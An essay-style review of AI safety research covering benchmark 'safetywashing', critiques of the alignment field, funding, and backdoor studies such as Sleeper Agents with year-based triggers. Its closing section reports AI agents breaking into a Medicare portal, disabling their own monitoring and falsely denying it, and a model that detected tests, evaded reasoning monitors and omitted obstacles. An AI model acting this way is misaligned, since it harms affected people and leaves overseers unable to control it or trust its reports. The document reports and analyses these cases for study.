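Companies can see how people use their models, which gives them more evidence of failure than anyone else has. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined how much companies publish about these failures. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published from January 2020 to March 2025. They searched the titles and abstracts for words connected with risks after release, such as misinformation, persuasion, hallucinations and use in hospitals.

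Only 4% of the companies' papers matched, compared with 6% of the universities'. These are shares of all papers on generative AI, whereas Silva's 0.8% for systems in use is a share of safety papers alone. If credit for each paper is split among institutions by their share of its authors, companies produced about eight papers on misinformation and six on behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion. None of the behavioural papers from companies or universities dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although families had already gone to court over such cases.

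A keyword search misses papers that use other words. The listed terms for medicine were hospitals, health insurance and clinicians, so a paper that mentioned only patients might not count. Strauss and colleagues also use a broader definition of safety than Silva, one that includes the reliability of ordinary products. By that definition, 16% of companies' papers were about safety, compared with 12% of universities' papers. The study comes from the AI Disclosures Project and was funded by three foundations. Strauss and colleagues recommend that companies open their usage data to outside researchers.

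Companies can learn from failures in use without publishing much about them. Strauss and colleagues note that companies revise their models in response to users' experience and to attacks by their own testers. A company can fix a fault the same week without writing a paper about it, and its publication rules may discourage one. But its rivals may then repeat the mistake. In aviation, the public inquiry into the Comet crashes helped other aircraft makers avoid the same faults. Strauss and colleagues suggest giving approved academics limited samples of usage records, giving auditors more, and protecting companies from some lawsuits over what the records reveal.

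### Safety scores that follow ability

Without real catastrophes to learn from, safety researchers rely heavily on benchmarks. A benchmark is little help if its scores improve whenever models become more capable, because a safety team's results would then rise with each new model even if its own method did nothing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens. The title refers to presenting gains in ability as progress on safety.

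They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They rescaled each test to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that no test counted more because of its units. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the set of weights that spreads the models out as much as possible. If B_ij is model i's rescaled score on test j and w_j is the weight of that test, the model's ability score is

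c_i = Σ_j B_ij w_j.

This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results. Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by ability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. Without ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. If the rankings were exactly opposite, ρ would be −100%.

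Ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues regarded a safety benchmark with a similar correlation as largely another test of ability, and considered any correlation below 40% low. In the table below, higher scores always mean safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
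| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated attacks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

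About half of the safety benchmarks examined closely tracked general ability, so scores on them rose as models became more capable. But more capable models were also worse at resisting their users' opinions and knew more that could help people build weapons.

Two measures of the same property can give opposite results. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of two parts in the case where a model is always equally confident:

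(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

A lower Brier score is better. Model A is 70% confident and right 70% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, and it scores 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. Model B is 99% confident and right 95% of the time, so it is slightly overconfident, but it scores 0.0016 + 0.0475 = 0.049. B gets the better calibration score because it is more accurate. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that kept only the first term, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy.

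Ren and colleagues suggest several reasons why researchers use safety benchmarks whose scores rise with models' ability. People tend to call work safety research if a safety team did it, companies want to look responsible, and applicants describe their projects in terms that appeal to grant-makers. The Center for AI Safety, where most of the team works, helped create some of the benchmarks that had low or negative correlations with ability, including WMDP. But its director, Dan Hendrycks, also led the work on ETHICS, which had one of the highest correlations.

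Ability and safety could be highly correlated without ability causing safety, because companies that can afford the largest models can also afford more safety training. Ren and colleagues partly addressed this by testing base models, which have not yet had that training. Among these models, TruthfulQA scores still had a 69.7% correlation with ability.

Researchers can also use an ability test to study safety. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a hard question in front of a weaker judge, and researchers measure how much the argument improves the judge's accuracy. The questions may come from QuALITY, but the result that matters is the judge's improvement, not the systems' raw score on the test. Comparing two methods on the same model also avoids the problem. Ren and colleagues accept this in principle, but reply that researchers have often abandoned such rules once a benchmark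 became popular.

### Wentworth's argument about easy problems

Yann LeCun accused theorists of looking for lost keys under a street light because the light was better there. Wentworth (2024) used the same image in *The Field of AI Alignment* to argue that most alignment researchers work on problems where they can make progress and neglect the ones that determine whether humans survive AI much more capable than humans.

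He mostly assumes that these are different problems and refers readers to earlier essays for the evidence. Many researchers would dispute this assumption, and even theorists who share his worries disagree about which problems are central.

He then describes how selection could fill a field with easy problems. Alice spends several months on how to make a model reveal what it knows when nobody can check its answers. She learns why this is hard, but makes no progress and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, produces some small results and gets another grant. Suppose 100 people start on each problem, and each year funders renew only those with results, who are 10% of the people on Alice's problem and 60% of those on Bob's. After three years, about 22 people are still working on Bob's easier problem and probably nobody on Alice's. This would happen whichever problem was more valuable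 and, as in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, without anyone having to act in bad faith.

Wentworth concedes that the easy problems could be the right ones. Researchers in a healthy field also set aside questions they can't answer and work on those where they make progress. This part of his argument explains how the field could have gone wrong, but he relies on his starting point to show that it did.

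Next, he argues that companies favour convenient theories. If one adviser thinks safety is incompatible with racing to build advanced AI, and another thinks the two are just about compatible, an ambitious chief executive will adopt the second adviser's theory. This is plausible, and even a hostile reviewer who posted under the essay agreed that companies have a real incentive to believe alignment is easy.

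Wentworth also thinks that individual researchers avoid hard problems. In his account, a newcomer sees how hard a problem is, can't find a way to begin, switches to something easier, and then finds a reason to justify the switch. Some people surely do this, but the claim is almost impossible to test. He expects anyone who switches to find a justification, so a researcher with a good reason for choosing an easier problem would look the same to him as one with an excuse.

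The last part of his diagnosis concerns recruitment. He believed that most newcomers came through university clubs linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, and that few had the skills of a physicist with a doctorate. He therefore proposed recruiting physicists and letting them form a largely separate community. His account of newcomers was at least partly wrong, because in the years before he wrote, only about a fifth of participants in MATS, a well-known training programme for safety researchers, were undergraduates.

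A separate community of theorists could also have less feedback than the field Wentworth criticises. Bob's small results may be unimportant, but he can at least learn from an experiment that he is wrong, while a theorist may spend five years on the wrong problem and never find out. More sympathetic readers liked Wentworth's description of the incentives but doubted that everyone needs to work directly on the central problem, since curiosity about how models work can also lead to important discoveries.

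Defenders of tractable work say it builds tools. If interpretability researchers learn to read a small model's internal calculations reliably, others may later use the technique to check a dangerous one. Language models once looked like a diversion from the real problem of understanding language, and critics who dismissed them as shallow imitation underestimated how capable they would become. The comparison is encouraging, but developers could see language models improving on task after task, while safety researchers have fewer ways to tell whether a tool will contribute to a solution.

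### Models with planted faults

Researchers can get some early evidence by building a model with a deliberate fault and testing whether safety methods find or remove it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models. Training the models on examples that provoked bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the fault harder to find.

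In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's internal workings and training data as well as talk to it, while the fourth could only talk to it. This supports the claim that tractable work builds useful tools, since interpretability was one of the methods available to the successful teams.

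More recently, Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied versions of an OpenAI model from different stages of the same training run. They taught each version that the system grading it rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions acted to satisfy the grader more often. This worrying tendency grew during ordinary training, although the researchers planted the beliefs that revealed it.

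Planted faults may differ from natural ones, as the Mark 14 torpedo's dummy warheads differed from real ones. A model that learns to hide something from a few thousand examples may hide it less deeply than one that learns to do so over months of training. The experiments are still valuable because researchers know which fault they planted, and a method that cannot find a planted fault is less likely to find a natural one. Few conference researchers had made models with planted faults their main subject. Silva's count includes three papers on them, though much of this work appears in preprints and company reports.

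### Who pays for safety research

AI companies employ many of the researchers who work on catastrophic risk, but they don't publish comparable figures for their spending on it. The best-known philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In February 2025 it announced about $40 million in grants for technical safety research over five months, with more available if it received enough good applications. The four largest technology companies expected to spend about that much on data centres and equipment every half hour in 2026.

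Governments pay for some of the work too. Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners started a fund for alignment research with £15 million in July 2025. ARIA set aside £59 million for its programme on mathematical guarantees of safety. These announcements cover different periods and kinds of work, so adding them up would not give the field's annual budget.

EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that the research group Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Of the 28 main research groups, 20 were at universities. Nick Corvino, a writer on Chinese technology, said that independent researchers in China had "basically no money". Nobody can check this claim against the published figures on Chinese donations, because they don't list AI safety separately.

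Few of these funders are fully independent of the industry. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and the British fund's partners include companies. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their shares. If a large part of that money goes to safety research, the field will have more to spend, but its budget will depend more on the success of a company whose products it is supposed to examine. Grants from people who worry about AI could instead bias research towards finding danger. A funder with no stake in whether AI is found to be dangerous would be ideal, but might have little reason to pay for the research.

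### Incident reports and a shelved model

In 2026 AI systems began to fail in ways that resemble what safety researchers had warned about, though with much less serious results. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June. In one June case, an agent broke into an Australian government data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

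On 20 October OpenAI described two further cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the company thought this might be harmless persistence in finishing a task but had no satisfying explanation.

Like near misses in aviation, these cases let people learn before a disaster. They also show that an agent can evade its developers' supervision outside an experiment. But OpenAI investigates its own agents and decides what to publish, whereas an independent board investigates American air crashes. The number of cases is also hard to interpret without knowing how much work the agents did. If the company reports 40 cases next year, up from 19, its agents may have become worse or done more work, or its staff may have become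 better at catching failures.

OpenAI also gave up a product because of safety tests. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. Shelving a finished model in a competitive market is expensive, so this is much better evidence that safety research affects decisions than a policy document would be. Outsiders don't know how far the model fell short, or whether the company also had commercial reasons.

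In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) says that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. On two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file. The system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), adds that the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that detects a test may behave better during it than afterwards, so tests become less informative as models get better at detecting them.

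Repeated testing can also weaken safety tests. Suppose a test catches an unsafe model 80% of the time, and a developer adjusts the model and tests it again whenever it fails. If the adjustments did nothing and each test were independent, an unsafe model would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of passing at least one of five tests. Real adjustments often help, and repeated tests tend to catch the same faults, so the true risk may be much lower. A developer could reduce it further by holding some tests back until the end.

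OpenAI's agents broke into a system and weakened their own monitoring, yet only 20 of the 2,182 conference papers up to 2025 were mainly about monitoring or control. A large increase in such papers in 2026 and 2027 would suggest that the field had responded to these incidents. The evidence would be stronger if the increase began before funders offered new grants for these subjects, and if the resulting methods then reduced the rate of failures in use.
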